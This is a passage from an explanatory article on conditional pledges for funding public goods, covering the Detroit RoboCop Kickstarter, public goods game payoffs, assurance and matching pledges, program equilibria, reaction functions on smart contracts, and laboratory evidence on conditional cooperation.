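# Assurance contracts, matching pledges and smart contracts as conditional commitments among many parties

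## What problem do conditional pledges address?

A conditional pledge is a promise to contribute that takes effect only if others contribute as specified. Groups use such pledges to pay for public goods, which benefit everyone in the group whether or not they paid. Public goods tend to be underfunded because each person can enjoy them and leave others to pay, which economists call free-riding.

In February 2011, a Detroit group called Imagination Station began a campaign on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter to raise $50,000 in 45 days for a statue of RoboCop. When Michigan Public (2011) reported on the campaign, 81 backers had pledged $2,659. Kickstarter's *Why is funding all-or-nothing?* explains that the site charges nobody if a campaign ends short of its goal, and that organisers can't change the goal or deadline after the launch. A backer who pledged $20 was in effect offering the money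 on condition that total pledges reached $50,000.

The campaign contained a second conditional promise. Pete Hottelet, whose company makes real versions of products from films, had wanted to pay for a RoboCop statue himself. In Jalopnik's *This Is Detroit's New Robocop Statue* he explained the plan he had put to the organisers, which was that he would add his own money if the public got to $25,000 first. The public did, he gave another $25,000, and the campaign met its goal within six days, according to CBS News' *'RoboCop' Statue Fundraisers Reach Goal*. The final count in Domus' *The Internet's very local demand for RoboCop* was $67,436 from more than 2,700 people. Without Hottelet's share that leaves $42,436, or about $16 a head, which is below the target. (It does not follow that the campaign would have failed without him, since people who saw it still short in March might have given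 more.)

The bronze RoboCop statue now stands near a sidewalk in Detroit's Eastern Market, where people can see it whether or not they backed it. *Detroit's bizarre romance with its very own RoboCop statue reaches happy ending* (Williams and Householder, 2025) reports that people drove past in the dark, in a snowstorm, to look at it.

### The public goods game

Economists study free-riding with a simple exercise, the public goods game. In the version that Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr (2001), in *Are people conditionally cooperative?*, used, four people hold 20 points each and decide, without knowing what the others do, how many to put into a common project. A point that a player keeps is worth one point to that player. A point in the project pays 0.4 to every member of the group, including the person who put it there. If g stands for a contribution, player i earns

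20 − gᵢ + 0.4 × (g₁ + g₂ + g₃ + g₄).

If all four players contribute everything, the project holds 80 points and each player earns 32. If nobody contributes, each keeps 20. If three contribute everything and the fourth contributes nothing, the project holds 60 points and each player receives 24 from it. The three contributors end up with 24 each, while the free-rider also keeps his original 20 and ends up with 44.

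| Others who contribute all 20 | Player's earnings if he keeps his 20 | Player's earnings if he contributes his 20 |
|---|---|---|
| none | 20 | 8 |
| one | 28 | 16 |
| two | 36 | 24 |
| three | 44 | 32 |

In every row, keeping all 20 points yields 12 more than contributing them, because a player gets back only 0.4 of each point contributed and so loses 0.6 on each of the 20. What the others do shifts both columns by the same amount, so even learning that they are generous would not change the choice. Game theorists call such an option dominant, meaning that it is best whatever anybody else does. Four people who care only about their own points will therefore each keep 20, when they could each have had 32 if all had contributed.

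The 0.4 is the marginal return, the amount each member gets back from every unit anyone contributes. The dilemma exists when this figure is below 1, so that an individual gains by keeping a unit, but above 1 divided by the number of players, so that the group gains when the unit is contributed. With four players, the range is between 0.25 and 1. *Conditional Commitments and Cooperation in Public Goods* (Gürdal, Gürerk and colleagues, 2022) describes the game as a many-person prisoner's dilemma. The prisoner's dilemma is a two-person game in which each player gains by defecting whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both cooperated.

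Real players do not follow the prediction exactly. The 44 Zurich students in the experiment by Fischbacher and colleagues played once, anonymously, and their unconditional contributions still averaged 6.7 of the 20 points. But when groups play repeatedly, contributions typically decline, which Gürdal and colleagues treat as the standard laboratory result for the game without any supporting mechanism.

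### Goods that need a minimum

The project in this game yields a return from the first point contributed. A statue is different, because a tenth of the money does not buy a tenth of the benefit. Goods that a group gets only if it raises enough money are called threshold goods.

Suppose the same four people can build something that costs 40 points and gives each of them a benefit worth 16, but gives nobody anything if they raise less than 40. Keeping everything is no longer a dominant strategy. If the other three have put in 10 each, the fourth player's 10 points complete the sum and bring him 16, so he ends with 26 instead of 20. He is pivotal, meaning that his pledge decides whether the group reaches the threshold. His 10 points would add nothing if the others had already raised 40, and if they had raised only 5, he would lose his points unless someone refunded them.

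The game has two kinds of stable outcome, in which no player gains by changing his own contribution. Either nobody gives, or the group raises exactly 40 and nobody pays more than the 16 the good is worth to him. A refund helps avoid the first outcome, because a player who expects the others to hold back can still pledge 10 at no risk. It does little about who pays. Contributions of 16, 16, 8 and nothing also add up to 40, and the player who gave nothing ends up with 36.

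In the original game, the contributors have to set the threshold themselves. The project would do some good at any level of funding, so a group that says "all of it or none of it" is promising to withhold money that would have been useful. That promise is harder to believe than a sculptor's statement of what the bronze costs. Many real cases fall between these two. Hottelet thought a ten-foot statue was probably the minimum and fifteen feet would be great, which amounts to a threshold with a sliding scale above it.

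Some crowdfunding sites let organisers keep whatever they raise, even if it falls short of the goal. *All-or-Nothing vs Keep-It-All* (2016) compares this design with all-or-nothing funding and concludes that backers will pay less under keep-it-all, because they are more likely to pay for a project that never appears for lack of funds. In return, the organiser gets some cash and some proof that people want the product.

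### What makes a commitment credible

A player could try to break the deadlock by going first. If one player in the four-person game irrevocably commits all 20 of her points and the others keep theirs, she ends with 8 points and they end with 28 each. Her unconditional commitment lets the others free-ride and gives them no reason to follow her, because each still does 12 points better by keeping their points than by contributing them.

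A conditional pledge changes each player's incentive. Gürdal and colleagues study a rule under which each player can in effect pledge to contribute everything if all the others make the same pledge, and nothing otherwise. Suppose three of the four players have made this pledge. If the fourth joins, everyone contributes and he earns 32 points. If he refuses, the other three contribute nothing and he is left with 20. If one of the others has already refused, the condition fails and he keeps his points even if he joins. So joining is never worse than refusing, and it is 12 points better when the other three have joined.

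The agreement works largely because it requires everyone to join. If it required only three of the four, the three contributors would earn 24 each, still more than the 20 they would have had with no agreement, but the one who stayed out would earn 44, and each of them would prefer to be that one. A threshold of two would not help, because the two contributors would earn only 16 each. But a unanimity rule gives every member a veto, which makes it hopeless among 2,700 strangers on the internet. A lower threshold can survive a few refusals, but for the same reason it leaves room for free-riders.

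All of this assumes that people keep their promises. Suppose the other three players have paid in 60 points, and the fourth has promised to pay but hasn't yet. He ends up with 32 points if he pays and 44 if he doesn't. His promise is credible only if something prevents him from breaking it or makes breaking it worse for him than paying.

The law can hold people to a pledge if it is a contract and the sum is worth a lawsuit. In escrow, a third party or a program holds the money until the stated conditions are met, so the person who pledged it can't withhold it. Reputation binds people and governments that will need others' trust again, but has much less effect on an anonymous stranger. A program that controls the money can also enforce a pledge by paying out without further approval, though such a commitment is only as reliable as the program and the information it receives.

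Kickstarter pledges are less binding than money in escrow, because backers can cancel at any time before the campaign ends. The site collects the money and rules out cancellation only after a campaign closes successfully. Hottelet's condition seems to have been even less binding, since he describes a plan he discussed with the organisers. Neither arrangement controls how the organisers use the money afterwards. In Detroit, the sculptor finished the statue in 2017, and it then went into storage for years.

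### Four devices

An assurance contract is a set of pledges that an organiser collects if they reach a threshold and otherwise cancels or refunds. The RoboCop campaign was one. Nobody pays if the campaign fails, but people who expect it to succeed without them may still choose not to pledge.

A dominant assurance contract adds a refund bonus, which the organiser pays to everyone who pledged only if the campaign misses its threshold. In the 40-point example, suppose all four players must pledge 10, and each pledger is promised 1 point on top of the refund if anyone holds out. A player who pledges then ends up with 26 points if the others all pledge and 21 if they do not. A player who does not pledge ends up with 20 in both cases, so pledging is better whatever the others do.

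With a matching pledge, a donor promises to add a stated amount for each amount that others give, or a lump sum once they have given a set amount, as Hottelet did. In the public goods game, an outside donor who matched every point one for one would raise the contributor's return on each point from 0.4 to 0.8. Someone who counts only his own points would still lose by contributing, and the donor would have to add two points for each one to raise the return above 1.

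A smart contract is a program on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain jointly. It holds funds and moves them automatically when its conditions are met. Unlike the other three, it is a way of enforcing a promise rather than a particular kind of promise. A programmer can use a smart contract to implement a matching pledge or an assurance contract, with or without a bonus.

### Cooperation between programs

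Game theory has a stricter version of "I will if you will". In *Program Equilibrium*, Tennenholtz (2004) imagines two programmers who each decide whether to open a private resource, such as disk space, to public use. Each wants the other to share while keeping his own resource private, so they face a prisoner's dilemma. Instead of choosing directly, each gives a computer a program that can read the other's program before choosing.

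Tennenholtz's program cooperates if the other player's program is identical to it and defects otherwise. When both players submit it, both cooperate. If a player submits anything else, the other program defects, and the most he can get is the payoff for mutual defection, which is lower than the payoff for mutual cooperation. Neither player gains by switching, even though they meet only once. Tennenholtz calls such a set of programs a program equilibrium and presents it as a way to give exact meaning to instructions of the form "I will cooperate if you will cooperate". *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* calls programs of this sort CliqueBots and lists forerunners of the idea from 1984, 1988 and 1998.

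The construction extends to any number of players. In the four-person game, suppose every player submits the same program, which contributes 20 points if all the programs are identical and nothing otherwise. Each player then earns 32. A player who submits a different program earns at most 20, because the other three contribute nothing. The unanimous pledge produced the same payoffs. Neither device guarantees the good outcome, since four programs that always keep their points are also in equilibrium.

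Assurance contracts, matching pledges and smart contracts closely resemble Tennenholtz's idea in the unanimous four-person case, but less so elsewhere. His program inspects the rule the other player has adopted, whereas a Kickstarter pledge depends on a sum of money, regardless of why anyone gave it. That is partly an advantage. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, criticises the identical-copy program as fragile. Two players who both want to cooperate will both defect if their programs differ by a stray space, whereas two backers of a statue do not have to agree on any wording. An advantage of the programs is that Tennenholtz can assume the players carry out whatever action their programs select, while people who pledge money to each other have to find a way to ensure that the pledges are carried out.

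## Does a pledge that depends on others' actions do what a program that reads other programs does?

A reaction function is a rule that fixes a player's action for every combination of the other players' actions. The pledge "I will give $20 if the others give $49,980" is only part of one, because a complete reaction function would also specify what the backer does at every other total. When the action is a contribution to a public good, the rule is a contribution schedule. A reaction function depends only on what the other players do, while Tennenholtz's programs read the rules the others have adopted.

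### Four reaction functions and any number of programs

In one version of the prisoner's dilemma, two players earn 2 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 3 and the cooperator earns 0. Each player has four possible reaction functions: always cooperate, always defect, match the other player, or do the opposite. The table shows which pairs of actions (C for cooperate, D for defect, player 1's action first) are consistent with both players' reaction functions.

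| Player 1's rule | Player 2 always cooperates | Player 2 always defects | Player 2 matches | Player 2 does the opposite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | C, C | C, D | C, C | C, D |
| Always defect | D, C | D, D | D, D | D, C |
| Match | C, C | D, D | C, C or D, D | none |
| Do the opposite | D, C | C, D | none | C, D or D, C |

Each pair of actions in the table is a fixed point, meaning that both players are doing what their reaction functions prescribe. Two players who match each other have two fixed points, because they keep their promises whether they both cooperate or both defect. If one player matches and the other does the opposite, there is no fixed point.

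Kalai, Kalai and colleagues (2010), in *A commitment folk theorem*, treat such cases as a reason not to let commitments depend on actions. They imagine two shops that each advertise a product at $500 and promise to undercut any competitor by $50. No pair of prices can satisfy both advertisements. They propose making each commitment depend on the other commitment instead. Each shop would undercut the price printed in the other's advertisement, rather than the price the other ends up charging. Both shops would then sell at $450, and every pair of advertisements would lead to exactly one pair of prices.

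Their second example is a divorce with the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma. Each spouse can hire a tough lawyer, who is always aggressive, hire a flexible lawyer, who cooperates only with another flexible lawyer, or go without a lawyer. Hiring the flexible lawyer is never worse than any alternative, and if both spouses do so, they cooperate. The flexible lawyer's cooperation depends on the other side's choice of lawyer, since he is aggressive even towards an unrepresented spouse who cooperates.

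There is no limit to the number of such programs, even for a game with only two actions, and Tennenholtz uses this to extend his result from the prisoner's dilemma to any game. Everyone again submits the same program, and if all the copies match, each player does their part in an agreed plan. If one player's program differs, the others act to keep that player's payoff as low as they can. The players can sustain any plan that gives each of them at least this minimum. Game theorists call such a result a folk theorem, after a similar result for repeated games.

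### Mediators and commitment functions

A mediator is a party or device that acts for the players who delegate to it, and its actions depend on which players have delegated. Monderer and Tennenholtz (2006) stress that players remain free to act for themselves instead. The unanimous pledge of Gürdal and colleagues is a mediator that contributes only if all four players delegate.

Suppose three players delegate and the fourth contributes 20 points on his own. The mediator still contributes nothing for the other three, and the fourth player ends with 8 points. A reaction function would have taken his 20 points into account. Like a program that reads other programs, the mediator responds to whether others have committed themselves, but it checks only whether each player has delegated and doesn't compare texts. Gürdal and colleagues also prove that when everyone delegates, no group can leave together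 in a way that benefits all its members.

Heitzig's conditional commitment functions, which date from 2019, are closer to reaction functions. *Provision of Public Goods via Unilateral but Mutually Conditional Commitments* (2025) describes the current version. Each player submits a schedule stating the most they will contribute for every combination of the others' contributions, and this limit may never fall as the others give more. The mechanism then implements the largest set of contributions within everyone's limits. Two players who match each other therefore both contribute in full. "Do the opposite" is not a permitted schedule, so neither of the awkward cases in the table can arise.

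The paper proves that players can reach any outcome that leaves everyone at least as well off as without the mechanism, using schedules that no single player gains by changing. If groups can change their schedules together, only outcomes in the core remain stable. These are the outcomes where no group could make all its members better off by contributing among themselves while everyone else gave nothing extra.

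This is a demanding test, but an outcome with a free-rider can pass it. In the four-person game, three contributors can earn 24 each while a free-rider earns 44. The three cannot all earn more than 24 without his help, and he would not join any other plan because 44 is the most anyone can earn in the game. The outcome is therefore in the core, even though it may look unfair to the contributors.

### What players can sustain with reaction functions

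In *Smart contracts and reaction-function games*, Gudmundsson and Hougaard (2026) ask what happens if players can commit to any reaction function, for instance by depositing money with a smart contract that carries it out. An outcome can occur only if it is a fixed point of the functions the players submit. A set of functions is an equilibrium if no player gains by switching to a different function and one of the fixed points is at least as good for everybody as any other.

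The prisoner's dilemma then has exactly one cooperative solution, in which each player cooperates if and only if the other does, and both earn 2. A player who switches to unconditional defection earns 1, because the other then defects too. One who switches to unconditional cooperation still earns 2. If a player switches to doing the opposite of what the other does, there is no fixed point, meaning that no pair of actions fits both commitments. Gudmundsson and Hougaard rank this below every outcome that can occur.

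More generally, they prove that two players can sustain an outcome if and only if it gives each of them at least the maxmin payoff, the most a player can guarantee himself whatever the other does. Defecting guarantees 1 in the prisoner's dilemma, so mutual cooperation and mutual defection both qualify, while an outcome that leaves someone with 0 does not. In the proof, each player commits to do his part if the other does hers, and to answer any other action with whatever hurts her most. If she deviates, she gets the lowest payoff her new action can bring, which by definition cannot exceed her maxmin payoff.

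The result resembles Tennenholtz's, but the guaranteed minimum can be lower. In matching pennies, two players each show a coin, and one wins a point from the other if the coins match and loses a point if they differ. In every equilibrium in reaction functions, one player always shows the same side and the other reacts to it and wins. In Tennenholtz's model, programs can randomise and they act simultaneously, so a player whose program tosses the coin breaks even on average. Conditioning on actions is more powerful in this respect, because a program can read another program's instruction to toss a coin but not the result of the toss.

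The results rest on two assumptions. One is that each player judges a set of commitments by the fixed point he likes best. Suppose instead that two players each expect the worst fixed point. If both match, each expects mutual defection and a payoff of 1. Either could do better by cooperating unconditionally, because mutual cooperation, worth 2, would then be the only fixed point. But the other player could then earn 3 by defecting, so no cooperative equilibrium survives. Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma therefore depends on either optimism or a mechanism, such as Heitzig's, that always carries out the highest fixed point and so makes the optimism correct.

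The other assumption, that having no fixed point is worse than any other outcome, matters little in the prisoner's dilemma. If incompatible promises led both players to defect, a player who caused the incompatibility would still be worse off, earning 1 instead of 2.

Gudmundsson and Hougaard prove that in any game with at least four players, or with three who have at least three actions each, every outcome can be an equilibrium. In the public goods game, for example, it can be an equilibrium for one player to give all 20 of her points and the rest to give nothing, even though she ends with 8 points and could have kept 20.

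Suppose four players sit in a circle, with any outcome as the target. Each commits to his target action unless his left neighbour keeps to the target and his right neighbour does not, in which case he also departs from it. If only player 2 departs, player 1's commitment requires him to depart too, while player 2's requires her to return. At every outcome except the target, at least two players are breaking their commitments. A single player who rewrites her function can remove only her own violation, so she can never create a new fixed point. The woman who gives 20 points keeps giving them because any refusal would leave the group with no outcome.

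Gudmundsson and Hougaard describe the ranking as a convention, not a punishment that anyone imposes, but in this proof only the ranking deters her. A contract that found no fixed point would presumably return everyone's deposit, so she would get her 20 points back. With such a refund, any player could secure at least 20 points by committing to give nothing, because she would keep her own points whether or not the others' promises were compatible. No outcome that left a player with fewer than 20 points could then be an equilibrium.

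Their own remedy is to concentrate on safe reaction functions, which give a player at least her maxmin payoff at every combination of the others' actions. "Cooperate if and only if the other does" is safe because it yields 2 or 1 and never 0. A function that tells a player to give 20 points while the others give nothing is unsafe. If playing safe is already an equilibrium of the ordinary game, as it is in the prisoner's dilemma and the public goods game, then players can also reach any outcome that improves on it for some and harms nobody, still using safe functions. (This does not work in every game. Gudmundsson and Hougaard construct one with two players and three actions each that has no safe equilibrium.)

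Safety rules out outcomes in which somebody is worse off than if she had never taken part, but it doesn't rule out the one in which a free-rider gets 44 points. Each of the other three players can promise to give 20 if the remaining two give 20 and the free-rider gives nothing, and to give nothing in all other cases. These promises are safe, and any of the three who backs out drops from 24 points to 20.

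### Matching the average, rounded down

Gudmundsson and Hougaard therefore add conditions that single out a rule anyone could adopt. They consider functions under which a player never gives less because the others give more, which guarantees that a fixed point exists. Whatever rule the others share, a player who uses the chosen rule should also do at least as well as if she adopted theirs. This requires her to match the others whenever they all give the same amount. She should also respond in the same way to situations that affect her payoff in the same way. In the public goods game, only the others' total affects her payoff, so she should respond to three partners who give 20, 10 and 0 as she would to three who give 10 each. The only rules that meet all these conditions match the average of the others' contributions, rounded up or down to a whole number.

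Suppose four players have 20 points each, and each pledges to match the average of the others' contributions, rounded down. Everyone giving 20 is a fixed point, worth 32 points to each player, but so are everyone giving 10 and everyone giving nothing. A contract can find the highest fixed point by starting everyone at 20 and applying the pledges repeatedly until no contribution changes.

Now let one player commit to giving 0 while the other three keep to the rule. The contract would calculate as follows.

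| Amount that each of the three gives | Average of the others' contributions | Rounded down |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | (20 + 20 + 0) / 3 = 13.33 | 13 |
| 13 | (13 + 13 + 0) / 3 = 8.67 | 8 |
| 8 | (8 + 8 + 0) / 3 = 5.33 | 5 |
| 5 | (5 + 5 + 0) / 3 = 3.33 | 3 |
| 3 | (3 + 3 + 0) / 3 = 2.00 | 2 |
| 2 | (2 + 2 + 0) / 3 = 1.33 | 1 |
| 1 | (1 + 1 + 0) / 3 = 0.67 | 0 |

No money moves during these steps. They end with everybody giving 0, and the free-rider keeps his initial 20 points instead of earning 32 by following the rule. Smaller evasions also earn him less than following the rule. If he commits to 19, the others settle at 19 too, and he earns 31.4.

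Rounding up would make it worthwhile to give slightly less. If one player committed to 18, the others would each see an average of 19.33 and round it up to 20, and he would earn 33.2. Rounding up is also unsafe at this marginal return. If the others gave one point between them, a player who rounded up would have to give one as well and would end with 19.8.

When everyone but one person follows the rounded-down rule, the followers always end up giving exactly what that person gives. This holds for a group of any size, because the average that each follower calculates stays below her own contribution until she has come down to his level. If one of 2,700 backers gave nothing, the rest would end up giving nothing too. The rule therefore has the same weakness as a unanimity requirement, although it can settle at a low level of contributions where a pledge that required unanimity would fail.

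A further theorem shows that rounding the average down is the best safe rule for the group only if the marginal return is very low. With four players and 20 points each, the return must be below 20/79, or about 0.253. At the usual 0.4, safe rules can allow far larger contributions. For example, a player whose partners give 10 each could contribute all 20 of her points and still end with 20.

Gudmundsson and Hougaard also simulated the four-player game with a return of 0.4. The simulation started with a list of 500 pure free-riders, drew four at random for each game, and periodically replaced the worst performers with slightly altered copies of the best. After 100 runs and a total of 15 billion games, the typical surviving rule was close to the rounded-down average when the others gave a lot. The surviving rules were more erratic when the others gave less, probably because few of the later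 games had such low totals. The program always carried out the highest fixed point, so the simulation shows which rules do well when players can count on that outcome. It doesn't show that players could reach it by themselves.

### What players lose without access to programs

A reaction function responds the same way to a committed cooperator and to someone who happens to contribute. In the table for the prisoner's dilemma, a player who matches reaches mutual cooperation with both another matcher and someone who always cooperates. This seems harmless between two people, but in a larger group the unconditional contributor weakens the threat against free-riders.

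Suppose one of the four players always gives 20, two match the average rounded down, and the fourth gives nothing. The two matchers settle at 10 each instead of falling to zero. The free-rider earns 36, more than the 32 he would get by joining in. Programs could prevent this by contributing only if every other player had adopted the reciprocal rule. The player who always gives 20 would then have a reason to adopt it too.

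A reaction function also cannot respond to what another player *would have done*. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that does this using logic. The program cooperates if it finds a proof, up to a fixed length, that the other program will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. Critch and colleagues showed in 2022 that two copies of this program cooperate if the permitted proofs are long enough, even though each cooperates only if it can first prove that the other does. The program also cooperates with differently written programs and cannot be exploited, provided that everything its logical system proves is true.

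In a group, programs that read each other can also identify which player deviated first. Tennenholtz's programs compare texts, so they can detect which player submitted a different one and all act against him. If players see only actions, they can't distinguish a member who stops contributing in order to punish a free-rider from another free-rider. In the table for the rounded-down average, the three followers therefore reduce their contributions in response to one another as well as to the free-rider.

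Reaction functions also leave open which fixed point the players will reach. Programs that finish running produce one result, but getting them to finish may take careful design, because two programs that each simulate the other before acting could run forever. Oesterheld avoids this with a program that cooperates outright with a small probability and otherwise does whatever the other program does against it. When two such programs play each other, one of the nested simulations eventually cooperates outright, and the programs above it copy that choice. Matching the other player has two fixed points, mutual cooperation and mutual defection, and these programs reach the cooperative one.

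Players who use reaction functions need either an outside rule for making that choice, such as "carry out the highest", or time to settle on an outcome gradually. Oechssler's *Solving Dilemma Games with Evolving Conditional Commitments* takes the second approach. If players face the same dilemma repeatedly and keep revising binding conditional commitments in a way that others cannot exploit, their contributions converge on an outcome where no one can be made better off without making someone else worse off.

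### What they gain

People can read a reaction function if its rules are simple. A schedule that depends on three partners' total has 61 entries, one for each total from 0 to 60, and Fischbacher and colleagues collected similar schedules from students. The rule "match the average, rounded down" is even shorter. But a schedule that treated each partner separately would need 9,261 entries, too many for people to read easily.

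Reaction functions also avoid the fragility of Tennenholtz's identical-copy program. So do programs that simulate one another, because they respond the same way to any two programs that behave the same way, as *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* points out. But even with two players, simulation-based programs cannot sustain every outcome that Tennenholtz's programs can.

Pledges are also easier to compute. The contract in the example above took seven rounds of arithmetic to reach zero, and the same procedure always reaches the highest fixed point if no one gives less when others give more. Comparing the texts of two programs is just as easy, but simulating a program or searching for proofs about it can take far longer. Tennenholtz had to restrict players to a language without loops to ensure that every program would finish.

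Finally, the players need not reveal how they reach their decisions. In *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices*, Sun, Stephenson and colleagues (2023) expect some software agents to refuse to disclose their parameters or let others simulate them, for privacy or commercial reasons. An intermediary could vouch for such agents, but others might bribe it to lie. Duclaux and colleagues model partial disclosure, in which a program receives only a probability for each program the other player might have submitted. In practice, a player might be able to question the other's system without seeing inside it, or know only which company built it.

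A member's contribution schedule shows the others how much she will pay, but not why. She may not want them to know even that much. If the schedule shows that she will still give 20 points when one member gives nothing, each of the others has a reason to try to be the one who gives nothing.

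## What contribution schedules do people submit when asked?

Economists have collected contribution schedules from thousands of people, mostly with a procedure that Fischbacher and colleagues introduced in 2001. The procedure is a variant of the strategy method, in which participants say in advance what they would do in each possible situation. The first participants were the 44 Zurich students who played the four-person game described earlier.

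### How the procedure works

The students first answered ten control questions about the payoffs, all correctly. Each student then made two decisions without knowing what the others had done. The first was an unconditional contribution, a single number from 0 to 20. For the second, the student filled in a table with 21 rows, entering what he or she would give for each average, rounded to a whole number, that the other three group members might give. When everyone had finished, a participant threw a four-sided die to pick one member of each group. That member contributed according to the table, and the other three made their unconditional contributions.

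Suppose three members have unconditionally given 4, 6 and 8 points, and the die selects the fourth. The others' average is 6, and her table lists 5 for that average, so she gives 5 whatever her own unconditional contribution was. The project then holds 23 points and pays 9.2 to each member, which leaves her with 24.2 points and the member who gave 4 with 25.2.

Any row might turn out to count, so participants had a reason to fill in every row honestly. Someone who cared only about his own points would enter 0 in all 21 rows. The students knew they would play only once, so nobody could gain by building a reputation for generosity.

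Only one member's table takes effect in each group, and it is applied to the other three members' fixed contributions. No table depends on another, as it would if all four members had submitted programs or binding schedules. Gudmundsson and Hougaard point out that there is therefore no need to find a fixed point.

Whether one player's table is binding or everyone's is also changes what a selfish player should do. Suppose the member picked by the die matches the others' average exactly. If one of the other three gives an extra point, the average rises by a third of a point, and so does the matcher's contribution. Ignoring rounding, the giver gets back 0.4 × 1⅓, or about 0.53. If all three of his partners had binding schedules that matched the average, an extra point from him would lead each of them to give one more, and he would get back 0.4 × 4, or 1.6. A selfish player should therefore enter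 zeros in the Zurich experiment, but he might do better with a matching schedule if everyone's table were binding. The Zurich tables show how people want to respond to others' giving, which may differ from what they would commit to in order to influence others.

### Conditional cooperators and free-riders

Half of the students (22 of 44) were what Fischbacher and colleagues called conditional cooperators, whose schedules rose with the others' average contribution. Thirteen (30%) were free-riders who entered 0 in every row. Six (14%) nearly matched the others up to an average of 10, then gave less as the others gave more. The remaining three fitted none of these patterns, including one who would give a single point whatever the others did.

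Most of the 22 conditional cooperators tended to contribute slightly less than the others' average. Four matched it exactly, and only 11.9% of the entries in the group's tables were above it.

In *Conditional cooperation*, Thöni and Volk (2018) pooled 17 replications with more than 7,000 participants. Conditional cooperation was again the most common pattern and free-riding was frequent, while people who gave a fixed positive amount regardless of the others were very rare. They also found that researchers had not always used the same criteria for the types, and refined the definitions. Under the original definition, a schedule that rose from 0 to only 3 points could count as conditional cooperation if it never fell.

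*Social Preferences, Beliefs and the Dynamics of Free Riding* (Fischbacher and Gächter, 2009) reports a later Zurich experiment with 140 students, in which 55% were classified as conditional cooperators and 23% as free-riders. Another 12% had schedules that rose and then fell, and 10% fitted no type. With 23% free-riders, about 65% of randomly formed groups of four would contain at least one.

A table that lists only the others' average contribution doesn't show how evenly they contributed. *Variance, norms and cooperative behavior in public goods games* describes an experiment in which 120 participants saw sets of contributions that had the same average but varied by different amounts. They gave 5.2 points when the others all gave the same amount, 4.2 when the amounts varied moderately and 3.4 when they varied a lot. Gudmundsson and Hougaard's rule depends only on the average, so it would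 not account for this difference.

Unequal benefits had less effect on the schedules. Fischbacher, Schudy and Teyssier (2012), in *Heterogeneous Reactions to Heterogeneity in Returns from Public Goods*, gave two members of each group a return of 0.5 per point and the other two 0.3. Their 228 participants made lower unconditional contributions than when everyone received 0.4, but their average schedules hardly changed, so they probably gave less because they expected others to give less. A binding conditional pledge might avoid this drop, because the person making it doesn't have to guess what the others will give.

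Asking people how much they would give at each level of others' giving may itself encourage conditional answers. *Cycles of Conditional Cooperation in a Real-Time Voluntary Contribution Mechanism* raises this concern and describes an experiment without contribution tables. Groups of four played three-minute rounds in which members could add points one at a time but could not take them back. In roughly a fifth of the plays where members could watch each other's contributions grow, they waited for others before adding more, to a degree that would occur by chance only 5% of the time. These groups gave more than groups that saw the contributions only at the end of a round, but contributions fell over four rounds in both.

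### Running the schedules against one another

The published averages make it possible to calculate what would happen if all four tables took effect. Fischbacher and Gächter summarise the average schedule of their 140 participants as

own contribution = 0.956 + 0.425 × the others' average.

Suppose four players all submit this schedule, and a contract starts everyone at 20 points and applies the schedule repeatedly. The table shows the result, along with the same calculation for the average entries published in *Heritability of decisions and outcomes of public goods games*. (That study had about 280 participants, of whom 44% were conditional cooperators and 25% were free-riders. The calculation interpolates between the rows of their average table.)

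| Step | Fischbacher and Gächter's average schedule | Average schedule in the heritability study |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 20.0 | 20.0 |
| 1 | 9.5 | 10.0 |
| 2 | 5.0 | 6.2 |
| 3 | 3.1 | 4.2 |
| 4 | 2.3 | 3.2 |
| 5 | 1.9 | 2.6 |
| 6 | 1.8 | 2.4 |
| 7 | 1.7 | 2.3 |

Each sequence settles at the schedule's fixed point, where the schedule returns the same amount put into it. For the first schedule, that is 0.956 / (1 − 0.425), or 1.66 points. Each player then earns about 21 points, compared with 20 if nobody contributes and 32 if everyone contributes everything. Starting at zero instead of 20 leads to the same contributions, because each schedule has only one fixed point. A contract that always carried out the highest fixed point would therefore not help these players.

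The first calculation ends above zero only because the average participant gives 0.956 points when the others give nothing. Without that amount, contributions would fall to zero if people gave a fixed fraction of the others' average, even nine tenths.

Giving one point less than the others' average can have the same effect. If all four members do this, their contributions fall from 20 to 19, then to 18, and eventually to zero. If only one does and the other three match the average exactly, contributions hold steady as long as the contract rounds averages to the nearest whole number. The three matchers see an average of 19.67, which rounds to 20, so they keep giving 20 while the fourth gives 19. If two members give one point less, each of the two exact matchers sees an average of 19.33 and drops to 19. This lowers the average that the other two see, and everyone's contributions eventually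 fall to zero.

Four exact matchers, who each give the average of what the others give, could all keep giving 20 tokens, but only 13 of Fischbacher and Gächter's 140 participants submitted an exact-matching schedule. A group of four drawn at random from the 140 would have had about a 1 in 21,000 chance of containing only exact matchers.

### From schedules to behaviour

Fischbacher and Gächter also had the same 140 people play ten ordinary rounds, in new groups each time, and paid them for accurate guesses about the others' contributions. Half of the sessions began with the tables and half with the ten rounds. Average contributions started at about 8 points and fell by roughly 0.6 points per round. They declined in all six sessions.

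The guesses can be used to test whether the tables predict what people contribute. If a participant entered 5 in her table for when the others give 10, and she expects them to give 10, she should contribute 5. Actual contributions tended to lie between the amount in the table and the amount people expected from the others. Fischbacher and Gächter's estimates, which leave out the 10% whose tables fitted no type, imply that she would give about 7.5 points in the first five rounds and 6.7 in the last five. People were more cooperative than their tables implied, especially early on, perhaps because they hoped to encourage others.

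The tables predicted individuals' behavior only moderately well. Fischbacher and Gächter compared how steeply each person's table rose with how steeply that person's contributions in the ten rounds rose with what he or she expected others to give. The correlation was 0.39, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The stated expectations are also not entirely independent of people's own contributions, because, as *Cycles of Conditional Cooperation in a Real-Time Voluntary Contribution Mechanism* points out, someone who has already decided to give 10 points may assume that others will do the same.

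Fischbacher and Gächter then ran simulations to find out why contributions declined. They first assumed that all players contributed exactly what they expected from others, and revised their expectations as the real participants had. Contributions stayed close to 8 points. When the simulated players instead combined their expectations with the participants' tables, in the proportions estimated from the experiment, contributions fell much as they had in the laboratory. Fischbacher and Gächter conclude that contributions decline because most people only partly match others, and that free-riders merely speed up the decline.

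Giving every simulated player the average schedule made little difference until the last few rounds. Contributions then levelled off in the simulation but kept falling in the experiment. The 1.66 points calculated above are therefore probably too high for real groups.

### Are conditional cooperators confused?

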